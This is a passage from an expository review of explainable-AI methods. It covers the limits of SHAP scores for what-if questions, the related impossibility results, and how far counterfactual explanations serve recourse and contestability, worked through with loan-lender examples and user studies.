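An applicant who receives importance scores for a refusal may go on to ask whether a higher income alone would have been enough. Comparing the strict lender with its more lenient counterpart shows why the scores may not settle this. The lenient lender refuses an application only if the income is under 40,000 and the debts are also over 10,000. Like the strict lender, it refuses the applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 15,000, and approves the baseline applicant with 50,000 and 5,000. The lenders differ only on the mixtures of the two (1 is approval, 0 is refusal):

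| Income and debts | Strict lender | Lenient lender |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 and 5,000 (baseline) | 1 | 1 |
| 30,000 and 5,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 50,000 and 15,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 30,000 and 15,000 (applicant) | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value of income is the average of two effects: lowering the income while the debts are still 5,000, and lowering it once the debts are 15,000. For the strict lender this gives

$$\tfrac12(0-1)+\tfrac12(0-0)=-\tfrac12,$$

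and for the lenient lender

$$\tfrac12(1-1)+\tfrac12(0-1)=-\tfrac12.$$

Debts also get −1/2 from both lenders. The applicant therefore receives the same scores from each, but the lenient lender would approve them if they changed either figure, while the strict lender would approve them only if they changed both.

The third row of the table answers the applicant's question, since it keeps their debts the same and raises their income. Computing the Shapley values requires running the lender's model on that same application, but the result is then averaged with others and doesn't appear separately in the scores.

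### An average of several effects

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues make this point in general in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The effect of replacing one input with its baseline value is only one of the contributions that go into a Shapley value, so the value doesn't correspond to any particular action. Choosing a desirable baseline doesn't fix this, since the problem arose in the lender example even though the baseline applicant had been approved.

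Their simplest example has only one feature, so there is nothing to average over except the baseline. The model is

$$f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2,$$

and across the population *x* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the average output 0. Someone with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2 and therefore a score of +2. They know that their *x* is above average and that it counted in their favour, so they may conclude that raising it further would help. But 2 is the highest output this model can give. At *x* = 2 the output would be 1.

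A different problem arises when a model multiplies its features together. Kumar and colleagues show that if the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With two features at 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature scores 5. Yet adding 1 to the smaller feature would double the output to 20, while adding 1 to the larger one would raise it only to 11.

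They trace this to the linearity requirement, which suits additive models. Without linearity, a method could meet the other requirements by dividing the total equally among all the features that have any effect, which would be useless for a linear model. Shapley values divide the total equally in this way when the model is multiplicative.

### The impossibility theorem

These examples are tiny, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a larger model does not guarantee more reliable scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other method that is complete and linear.

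They treat a what-if question as a hypothesis test. An auditor sees the importance scores for one case and has to decide, for example, whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's output. The auditor can use any rule to turn the scores into a yes or no, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's sensitivity is how often it gives "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is how often it gives "no" when the correct answer is no. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest.

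An auditor who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of one half each. Always saying "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Either way the two add up to 1, and the theorem is that no rule can do better:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The theorem assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough for a model to behave one way near the case in question and quite differently further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this. The theorem also assumes that the baseline isn't confined to the small region that the question is about.

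The proof uses models that simply add up a separate contribution *fᵢ* from each feature. For these, completeness and linearity leave no choice about the scores. Feature *i* must get

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_i(X_i)\big],$$

its contribution at the actual value minus its average contribution over the baseline. Nothing in this formula depends on the slope of *fᵢ* at the actual value. One can therefore pick any behaviour near the case and then adjust the model further away until the score comes out at any number one likes.

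For example, two models might both output 0.4 at the applicant's income of 30,000 and 0.9 at a baseline income of 50,000, so income scores −0.5 in both. In the first model, the output rises steadily between these points. In the second, it falls to 0.3 at 35,000 and then rises. A raise of 5,000 would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

Suppose two such models have the same scores, and the auditor's rule returns "yes" for those scores with probability *p*. The rule is then right about the first model with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*. Its sensitivity is therefore at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*, which gives the bound.

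The result covers more than small changes to one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply it to recourse and to finding spurious features (those a model shouldn't rely on).

### Is the theorem only about worst cases?

The obvious objection is that nobody uses the worst model in the family. The theorem shows only what can happen, so SHAP could still work well on nearly every model that people actually train, and a sensible bank would probably notice the dip at 35,000.

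Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary cases on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing there too. On the tabular data, some methods that the theorem doesn't cover sometimes did better: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. This makes sense for questions about small changes, because a gradient is the rate at which the output responds to a small change, and it has no baseline that could obscure that response.

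They also calculated that, for one simple class of models, the sign of a score is misleading between 25% and 50% of the time. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the sign can carry some information, but an applicant who acts on it is taking a real risk.

The problem isn't limited to SHAP. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation of one output reveals about a model's other outputs. Suppose a person knows only that the model is a decision tree. Learning its output for one applicant rules out some trees, and learning the SHAP scores rules out more. They call the explanation informative if it reduces the number of different patterns of predictions that the remaining trees could make on a random sample of other applicants.

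If the tree can have any depth, SHAP scores are completely uninformative in this sense. The scores depend on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can make any predictions on a finite sample and still produce the given scores by adjusting its output elsewhere. SHAP scores are also uninformative when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, even though they recover each feature's contribution perfectly. They are informative when the trees have limited depth.

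Gradients are likewise uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the slope can't change too quickly. A counterfactual that is merely some input with a different output is also uninformative for trees of any depth. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest is more informative, because no closer input changes the decision.

Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative if it excludes even a little, so failing their test is a serious flaw. An explanation can pass and still not be useful. Their result also gives defenders of SHAP a possible response. People who train trees usually limit the depth, and a bank could publish that limit, or a limit on how sharply its model's output can change, along with the scores. The researchers suggest adding this kind of information. They also think the problem is less serious for debugging code than for explanations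 that must be reliable in court.

Linear models escape altogether. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states, the SHAP score of a feature in a linear model is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

the feature's weight times its distance from the average. (If SHAP fills in missing features from the known ones, this also requires the features to be independent.) If an applicant earns 20,000 less than average and income scores −0.2, each additional 10,000 will add 0.1 to the output. But to do this sum, the applicant has to know the average and know that the model is linear, and anyone who knows that much could just ask for the weights.

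A theorem about retraining matters to an applicant who plans to apply again next year. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which has computer-checked proofs, considers features that are closely correlated and have equal effects, such as two measures of the same income. If one of these features ranks higher in a model, the other ranks higher in some equally accurate model. So no ranking can be correct for each model, stay the same across models, and order every pair of features. In the paper's simulations with equal effects, the order flipped nearly half the time. Averaging SHAP scores over many trained models makes them more stable, but the averages describe the group of models, and the bank will use only one of them.

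### Scores for features that make no difference

Some researchers in formal explainable AI have a more basic complaint, that Shapley values can misrepresent which features are relevant to an output. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing an irrelevant feature alone never alters the output, and if changing it along with others does, changing only the others could have too. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones, even for the same output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

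Létoffé and colleagues have an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features that are each 0 or 1:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. Feature 1 settles the matter, because whenever it is 1 the output is 1, whatever feature 2 is. For SHAP, one needs the model's average output with various features fixed at their actual values. The average is 3/4 with neither fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 5/4 with feature 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The scores are then

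$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac34\big)+\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac54\big)=0,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\big(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\big)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14.$$

So feature 1, which decides the output, scores zero, while the whole score goes to feature 2, which makes no difference here. Knowing feature 1 raises the average output by a quarter when feature 2 is unknown and lowers it by a quarter when feature 2 is known, so the two effects cancel. Feature 2's score comes entirely from rows in which feature 1 is 0, and the case being explained is not one of them. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) attributes the problem to this use of irrelevant rows. Because SHAP averages over the whole range of inputs, outputs in a region with no bearing on the prediction can move the scores to almost any value.

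Létoffé and colleagues show that the same misleading pattern can occur in models smoother than this table. Their example is a continuous model whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

The scores in these examples are calculated correctly. They add up to 1/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 3/4, which is what SHAP is designed to divide among the features. They can still mislead a reader, because it is natural but wrong to take a score of zero to mean "changing this won't matter."

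Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing its input, so that a set of features is worth 1 if fixing those features guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Irrelevant features always score 0, and the method also works for outputs that are labels rather than numbers.

The repair doesn't help the loan applicant, though. At the strict lender, low income alone guarantees a refusal, and so do high debts alone. At the lenient lender, only the two together do. The corrected score for income is therefore

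$$\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$$

at the strict lender and

$$\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12$$

at the lenient one. Debts get 1/2 at both as well, so the applicant still can't find out from the scores whether one change would be enough. The corrected scores are also never negative, so they don't show which way to move a feature. They reliably separate features that can matter from features that can't, which is worth having, but it is a different question. (A feature's share of the minimal output-fixing sets does distinguish the two lenders.)

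It is less clear how often SHAP gets relevance wrong in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with those of nuSHAP, their program for estimating the corrected scores, on eleven datasets. They measured agreement about the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that there is "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and 0.70 for another decision tree, but 0.05 on insurance data with 85 features and 0 for images of handwritten digits.

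A disagreement between SHAP and nuSHAP also doesn't prove that SHAP is wrong. For complicated models, nuSHAP can't check whether a set of features guarantees the output, so it checks that no case in a sample contradicts the guarantee. With hundreds of pixels and a limited sample, many small sets will pass by chance. Létoffé and colleagues want scientists to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. That seems right for any conclusion that a feature made no difference. For other conclusions, the examples prove that the error is possible, but nobody has yet shown how common it is.

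### What people work out from scores and rules

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested Kumar and colleagues' argument on people. They showed crowd workers a case, the model's output and an explanation, and asked whether the output would go up if a certain feature went up. Each person practised on 15 items with feedback and then answered another 15 without it. There were 20 people for each type of explanation. The researchers also trained a program to answer the same questions from the same information:

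| Explanation | People correct | Program correct after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 60.3% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 64.9% |
| GAM | 45.7% | 63.5% |
| LIME | 69.4% | 99.7% |

(GAM stands for generalized additive model, one that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The explanation lists what each curve contributed.)

People with SHAP scores did no better than people with no explanation. They may have done slightly worse, perhaps because some took a positive score to mean that raising the feature helps, but with 20 people per group the difference could be chance. The program's results matter more here because it had 1,000 examples to learn from and no misconceptions about what a score means. SHAP still improved its accuracy by less than five points, so the scores mostly lacked the needed information, and better training for readers would not have supplied it. The test also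 used many different models instead of one chosen to make SHAP fail, which weakens the argument that the problem exists only in the worst case.

LIME did well because its weights suited the question. They come from a linear model fitted around the case, so the sign of a weight directly estimates whether the output goes up or down. Even so, only some participants learned to use it.

The order reversed when Chen and colleagues asked another set of participants whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which some people's missing ages had been filled in with the average. Participants saw the explanations for 1,000 cases plotted together. Those with SHAP scores were right 67.4% of the time, against 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with only the model's predictions. This supports the defence that SHAP was never meant for what-if questions. Kumar and colleagues grant that SHAP doesn't explicitly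 try to guide action. But they also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows and still used it to judge whether a model was ready for release, so people who read the scores need to be told what they aren't meant for.

If scores are a poor guide to what-ifs, rules might be better, since a rule such as "if alcohol is above 11%" gives the point at which the output changes. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared the two with 340 participants. One neural network rated wines and another sorted mushrooms, each from six features. Participants saw the whole network approximated by a small decision tree, a list of linear weights, or a mix of the two across trials. They first practised predicting the network's output and then had to change it by altering a single feature.

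On the wine what-if questions, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with rules 26.8%. For mushrooms there was no significant difference. People could follow the rules, since when participants could see the explanation, those with rules predicted the output for mushrooms 78.7% of the time, against 65.6% for those with weights. People with rules seem to have done worse on the wine what-ifs because they trusted the thresholds too much. They made smaller changes, and a simulation of their reasoning suggests that going further past the threshold would have worked more often. The tree that supplied the rules agreed with the network on 90% of the original cases, but its thresholds differed slightly from the network's.

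These weights described a linear model of the whole network, so unlike SHAP scores, they show the effect of a change directly. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 41.4%, but it shows that what-if questions are hard even with a more suitable explanation. Most attempts failed, even though Bin Rawshan and colleagues had already excluded another 300 people who didn't pass a comprehension check.

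### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on the inputs that would answer it. This works well for a single what-if question. One run on an income of 40,000 and debts of 15,000 distinguishes the strict lender from the lenient one, with no need to interpret the result.

Testing a what-if question directly on the model takes many runs when the question is broad. If the question is whether any combination of small changes would alter the output, the number of combinations doubles with each feature, so the number of runs grows exponentially. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for ten features. For images or long texts, the method therefore can't guarantee an answer in a practical number of runs. Exact Shapley values also take many runs, about 100,000 for ten features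 and 100 background cases, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. Anyone with enough compute for exact SHAP scores can therefore usually test the what-if question directly.

Like SHAP, running the model on altered inputs can involve combinations of features that never occur in real data, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, so changing the first feature alone creates an input unlike anything in the training data. A person asking one question can notice this and change the third feature to match, but SHAP averages over thousands of such inputs without showing them to the user.

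Asking a model what-if questions directly doesn't show which questions to ask. When a model has 200 features, an auditor has to choose which to test first, and a list of importance scores is a reasonable first guess. But Mothilal and colleagues found that changing features outside the top few can also alter the decision, so an auditor who starts from the scores should test some low-ranked features as well.

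Applicants have a more basic difficulty, since they usually can't run the model at all. A bank could solve this by letting refused applicants try other figures on its website. It would have to limit tries to protect its model and prevent people from gaming it. With only a few tries, applicants would again need help choosing which figures to enter.

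## Whether a counterfactual explanation is a definite and usable answer

At the strict lender, the refused applicant has one nearest route to approval, which is to have both an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000. The lenient lender refuses only people with both a low income and high debts, so the same applicant has two routes there, either 10,000 more income or 5,000 less debt. Both counterfactuals are true, but a search for the nearest changed input returns only one of them.

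Which one it returns depends on how the search compares income with debt. The usual method divides each change by the feature's typical spread among applicants:

| Typical spread of income and debts | Distance if income rises by 10,000 | Distance if debts fall by 5,000 | Resulting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 and 5,000 | 0.5 | 1 | Raise income |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | Pay off debt |

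The applicant and the lender's rule are the same in both rows, and only the other applicants differ. Barocas and colleagues describe two competing lenders with this problem. A year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's, so the lenders may explain the same refusal differently. Barocas and colleagues think the distance should instead reflect how much money, effort or time a change would take the person. But that varies from person to person, and the lender usually doesn't know it.

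### Five kinds of counterfactual

One could try to make counterfactual explanations definite by listing the properties a good one should have, as defenders of Shapley values did for importance scores. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine such properties and find seven combinations that no method can satisfy. The remaining combinations lead to five different kinds of counterfactual.

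Their example is a program that suggests an outing, based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

A necessary reason is a part of the actual case whose absence would have changed the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of new values whose presence would have changed it. Some reasons of each sort apply to a decision in general and others to a single case:

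| Kind | Example | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary, in general | The program never suggests the beach unless it is hot | No |
| Necessary, in one case | On a mild day with a climber, any other temperature would have changed the suggestion | No |
| Sufficient, in general | Mild weather always rules out the beach | Yes |
| Sufficient, in one case, whatever else changes | On a freezing day with a reader, heat would have ruled out the cinema | No |
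| Sufficient, in one case, if nothing else changes | On a freezing day with a reader, a preference for skiing would have changed the suggestion | Yes |

The freezing day with a reader has no necessary reason. The decision is still the cinema if the temperature changes to mild, if the activity changes to climbing, or if the temperature changes to mild and the activity to skiing. This is an example of one of the impossible combinations, since no method can always give an answer while naming only parts of the actual case and guaranteeing that any change to those parts would alter the decision.

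Nearly all existing methods, including all distance-based ones, produce the last kind of counterfactual in the table. Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method that always finds such a counterfactual is equivalent to ranking the candidates and returning the best. The methods differ only in their ranking, and the properties don't determine which ranking is right. So someone could accept all the properties behind this kind of counterfactual and still not know whether to tell the lenient lender's applicant about income or debts.

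Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because they are fewer and more concise. They base this on earlier research in cognitive science and did not test it on users. Necessary reasons also seem a poor fit for figures such as income. Changing the applicant's income from 30,000 to 20,000 wouldn't win approval, so income can't be a necessary reason unless someone first divides incomes into bands.

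### Whether people want the nearest change

A ranking can also be based on which changes people prefer. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd workers 20 invented loan refusals, each with two possible routes to approval. The workers preferred the nearer route in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

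This figure comes only from pairs for which the standard distance disagreed with a second measure, in which Choudhury and colleagues weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. It therefore doesn't show how often people prefer the nearest change in general. The weighted measure did worse than the standard distance, and the workers' comments suggest this was because people disagreed widely about what is hard to change. Of five possible changes, one worker ranked improving a credit score as the second easiest, and another ranked it as the hardest.

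In a follow-up, 41 people chose between two options in each of 25 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to estimate weights for how hard each person found each kind of change. In a second session with new refusals, participants preferred the option nearest by their own weights to the one nearest by the standard distance 80.2% of the time. Many also had limits. One said they couldn't realistically raise their income by more than 20%, and another would not consider any option that required a credit score above 780. The refusals were imagined and nobody had to carry out the changes, but 80.2% is still strong evidence for personal weights. A bank may not want to ask every refused applicant to make 25 comparisons, but it could easily ask about their limits.

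Researchers also judge counterfactuals by measures other than distance. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven common measures with ratings from 167 people. The 85 counterfactuals came from models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels and predict heart disease. Participants rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. Across all 85, only one measure correlated significantly with the average rating, at a modest 0.31. It is based on how close the changed input is to real examples of its new class, compared with examples of other classes. The correlations for number of changes and for distance were both between -0.1 and 0.1.

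The direction of the correlations also depended on the subject. Several measures of how much had changed correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms, while most correlations were positive for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But on their rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so unless they reversed the scale before the analysis, the preferences were the opposite. In either case, no measure worked for all three subjects, and combining measures did not reliably help.

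With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only large effects. Its results still cast doubt on using these measures instead of asking people, since a good substitute would have had a large effect. They are weaker evidence about advice, because participants rated explanations rather than choosing between actions, and nobody can make a mushroom edible by changing its smell.

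### Similar applicants, different advice

Two nearly identical people can get entirely different advice from their nearest counterfactuals. Suppose the lenient lender uses a typical spread of 10,000 for both features and refuses two applicants who each earn 30,000, one with debts of 19,900 and the other with debts of 20,100. The first needs to pay off 9,900 or earn 10,000 more, so the nearest counterfactual lowers debts. The second needs to pay off 10,100 or earn 10,000 more, so the nearest counterfactual raises income.

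Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method can provide recourse and be robust for every model. Their theorem covers any explanation that consists of one number per feature, which includes importance scores, and also counterfactuals if they are expressed as the difference between the changed input and the real one. An explanation provides recourse if it points towards some change that would achieve what the person wants, whenever one is within reach. It is robust if a small change in the input never makes it jump. For any reasonable way of defining what the person wants from the model, there is a continuous model for which no method meets both requirements.

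A model with a single feature *x* and the output *x*² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 2 and can change *x* by at most 2.

- If *x* is below −1/2, only lowering it works, so the explanation must be negative.
- If *x* is above 1/2, only raising it works, so the explanation must be positive.
- If *x* is between these values, either direction works.

A continuous explanation that changes from negative to positive must equal zero somewhere between *x* = −1/2 and *x* = 1/2. At that point it indicates neither direction, although moving in either would work. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, is continuous and gives zero at *x* = 0.

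The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse if any is within reach, so only robustness can fail. It fails only around inputs for which two or more changes tie for nearest. Ties are impossible if the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that every input on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. The strict lender's approved region is convex, but the lenient lender's isn't. The lenient lender approves an applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 30,000, and another with 20,000 and 5,000, but refuses someone halfway between them, with 35,000 and 17,500.

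Ties are rare, but everyone close to a tie has a near neighbour who gets quite different advice. If one requirement has to be dropped, Fokkema and colleagues would drop robustness, since advice that doesn't work defeats the purpose. They also suggest avoiding the conflict by returning all the directions that work instead of one. The two applicants at the lenient lender would then both learn that they can raise their income or pay off debt, with slightly different figures. This seems the right solution when there are only a few options.

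### When another model makes the next decision

If the lenient lender tells someone to earn 10,000 more and then adopts the strict lender's rule before they reapply, the advice fails. An applicant who also pays off 5,000 of debt would be approved under both rules, but would have to do more.

The new model need not be better than the old one. Many models can fit the same data about equally well and still disagree about individuals, a situation researchers call predictive multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the nearest input that every model in such a set would approve. For models that compute a weighted sum of the features, they approximate the set by an ellipsoid around the weights *θ̂* of the trained model. An altered input *x′* then satisfies all the models in the ellipsoid exactly when

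$$\hat\theta^\top x' - \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x'^\top H^{-1} x'} \;\ge\; t.$$

The first term is the trained model's score for *x′*, and *t* is the score needed for approval. The square root is a safety margin, equal to the largest amount by which any model in the ellipsoid could score *x′* below the trained model's score. It grows with *ε*, the limit on how much worse those models may fit the data than the trained model does. The matrix *H* describes how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change.

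The margin makes the advice more demanding. Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger *ε* always moves the counterfactual further from the original input. They also trained small neural networks on diabetes data and counted how many counterfactuals succeeded with every alternative network in a test set. When the alternatives came from retraining with different random starts, 98% of ElliCE's counterfactuals succeeded, compared with 86% of those from ROAR, an older method. When the alternatives came from deliberately altering the weights, the figures were 98% and 31%, but ElliCE's counterfactuals were 73% further from the original input than ROAR's.

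ElliCE's guarantee covers only the ellipsoid. For neural networks, it lets only the last layer vary, so a network with different earlier layers is outside the guarantee. For weighted sums, Turbal and colleagues also prove that the answer is unique and changes continuously. This doesn't contradict Fokkema and colleagues, since the inputs that pass the test form a convex region. The answer is unique only for the distance that Turbal and colleagues chose, so the proof doesn't show which counterfactual is best.

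*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) allows the set to contain models of different kinds, such as neural networks and decision trees. Sometimes no feasible change satisfies every model, either because it would demand too much of the person or because the models have no approved inputs in common. If one model approves only people with two to four years in their job and another only those with five or more, nobody can satisfy both. Jabbari therefore limits how demanding the change can be and, within that limit, looks for the change whose lowest score from any model is as high as possible.

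The search works like a repeated game between two players. In each round, one proposes the best change for a weighted mix of the models, and the other then gives more weight to the models that scored it worst. Jabbari proves that with a good enough search in each round, the proposals taken together approach the best possible result. In general, however, this guarantee applies to picking one of the proposals at random, so an applicant would receive a randomly chosen recommendation. The same guarantee for a single fixed recommendation requires the problem to be convex. In the experiments, larger budgets generally helped, while requiring approval from more diverse models could make success much less likely.

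Neither method protects an applicant against a change in the bank's policy or in the economy. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain their models after such changes, and that applicants who follow the explanations may also change the data. They report a simpler proposal by Wachter and colleagues, which is to treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the bank must approve the loan, whatever its current model's output. This protects the applicant better than a safety margin does, and it puts the risk on the bank, which controls the model. A bank would probably insist on a time limit and might set more cautious targets.

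### From a changed input to an action

Even if the model stays the same, raising one feature in real life can change others. *Algorithmic Recourse* proposes searching for the cheapest set of actions instead of the nearest input:

$$\arg\min_{A}\; \text{cost}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(x^{A}\big) = y^*,$$

where *xᴬ* is the person's profile after the actions *A*, including their side effects.

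In the paper's savings example, the model's score is the applicant's salary plus five times their savings, and the applicant is 25,000 short of approval. Because people in the example save 30% of what they earn, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, for a total of 2.5. A raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000 is enough, compared with the $25,000 needed if savings stayed the same.

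A person who acts on a counterfactual is sure to reach the input it describes only if the features they change don't affect any others. Otherwise, they also have to keep the other features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. Some features, such as a credit score, can't be set directly but change as a result of other actions.

*Algorithmic Recourse* also compares the two approaches on real German credit data. A model rated a 32-year-old man as a risk when he asked to borrow 1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual made him six years older. The actions requiring the least effort were to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment to 22 months. For 50 people, advice taken directly from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the easiest actions with one type of model, and 65% more with another. But the researchers calculated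 effort using causal equations they had fitted to the data, so the advantage depends on how reliable those equations are.

The true causal equations are usually unknown, so *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach. Wachter and colleagues defend ordinary counterfactuals by citing the difficulty of building accurate causal models. That difficulty is a good reason to avoid promising exact results, but it doesn't justify holding savings fixed while salary rises. Doing so assumes that salary has no effect on savings, which is probably a worse assumption than a rough estimate of the effect.

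Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation can also mislead through what it leaves out. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment, but an explanation mentions only income. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets their length of employment and may be refused again. An applicant who waits for a raise gains on both features and needs a smaller raise than the explanation suggested. Neither can know this, because the explanation includes only features that need to change. A bank could avoid much of this problem by also listing the features that applicants should not let get worse.

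An applicant can also overshoot the recommended change. If a model favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, someone who waits too long loses the benefit. Loan decisions also aren't always yes or no. Following a counterfactual may lead to a loan at a high interest rate, while a low rate would require quite different changes. Somebody has to choose the target rate, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose the most profitable one.

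To give advice that suits an applicant, a lender would need to know about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to increase people's control would require them to give up privacy. Offering several options reduces the problem, since applicants can choose using what they know about their own lives.

### The smallest change and the grounds for a complaint

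A counterfactual that helps someone do better next time may be useless for challenging the decision they already have. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a rejected job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he had been white, but this is a larger change under the distance measure. The explanation he receives therefore mentions only his experience, although his race gives him grounds to complain.

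Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the larger change. They think a counterfactual is relevant to a complaint, however near it is to the actual case, if it changes a feature the decision-maker wasn't allowed to use and the effect is robust enough to justify a review. One counterfactual is unlikely to serve as both advice and grounds for a complaint of discrimination, since people can't change their race, sex or age. Barocas and colleagues had already warned that searching for easy changes could hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, and leave people thinking the result had been in their control.

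Wachter and colleagues often preferred a diverse set of counterfactuals to the single nearest one, and thought that the right distance measure and the relevant set depend on the case. Their method allows a search that changes only race, and in their own law school test, two of the students' counterfactuals changed race.

This answers the objection to the method, but not to how companies are likely to use it. Kenji and the employer are opponents in this dispute, so an employer that chooses which true counterfactuals to disclose has a reason to leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose their own questions and put several to the model.

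Some see the computation required as an obstacle, because features can matter in combination. A model might reject a woman of colour who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of colour. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of protected features. This seems manageable, because ten yes-or-no features have only 1,023 combinations, and a computer can run a typical hiring or lending model that many times very quickly.

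Proxies are a more serious difficulty. If the model never receives an applicant's race but uses their postcode, no counterfactual can change race, and the applicant has to think of asking about the postcode. Applicants may also not know which facts about themselves matter legally. Huang and Grote suggest giving them a case worker who knows the law and the model and can help them choose questions. The number of questions would again have to be limited, partly because the answers could reveal private information. A regulator with full access to the model would not need such a limit and could run the protected-feature tests on every rejected applicant.

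Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find errors in the data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She can notice the mistake only if her counterfactual happens to include that ratio, so it would be simpler for the bank to show her the figures it used and ask whether they are correct.

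## Whether contrastive and counterfactual explanations help people understand and decide

An explanation may satisfy people, increase their trust in the model, help them predict its other outputs, or improve their decisions. It can do any one of these without the others. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that the strict lender would have approved an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000. The applicant may like this answer and trust the bank more, yet wrongly expect that an income of 60,000 would make up for debts of 15,000. Even an applicant who can predict the lender's decisions perfectly may make a bad decision, such as leaving a secure job to reach the income target.

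Researchers who propose new kinds of counterfactual often don't check for any of these effects. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 117 papers and 100 methods and found user studies of some kind in 36 papers. Researchers tested their own method on people in 25 papers and compared it with another method in only 7. (The 21% that later papers quote seems to be those 25 papers out of 117.) These counts are five years old, but the share of papers with user studies was falling at the time.

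Keane and colleagues add that many of the tests compared counterfactuals with giving people no explanation. Such tests can show that people benefit from some explanation, but not that counterfactuals are the best kind.

### Predicting what the model will do

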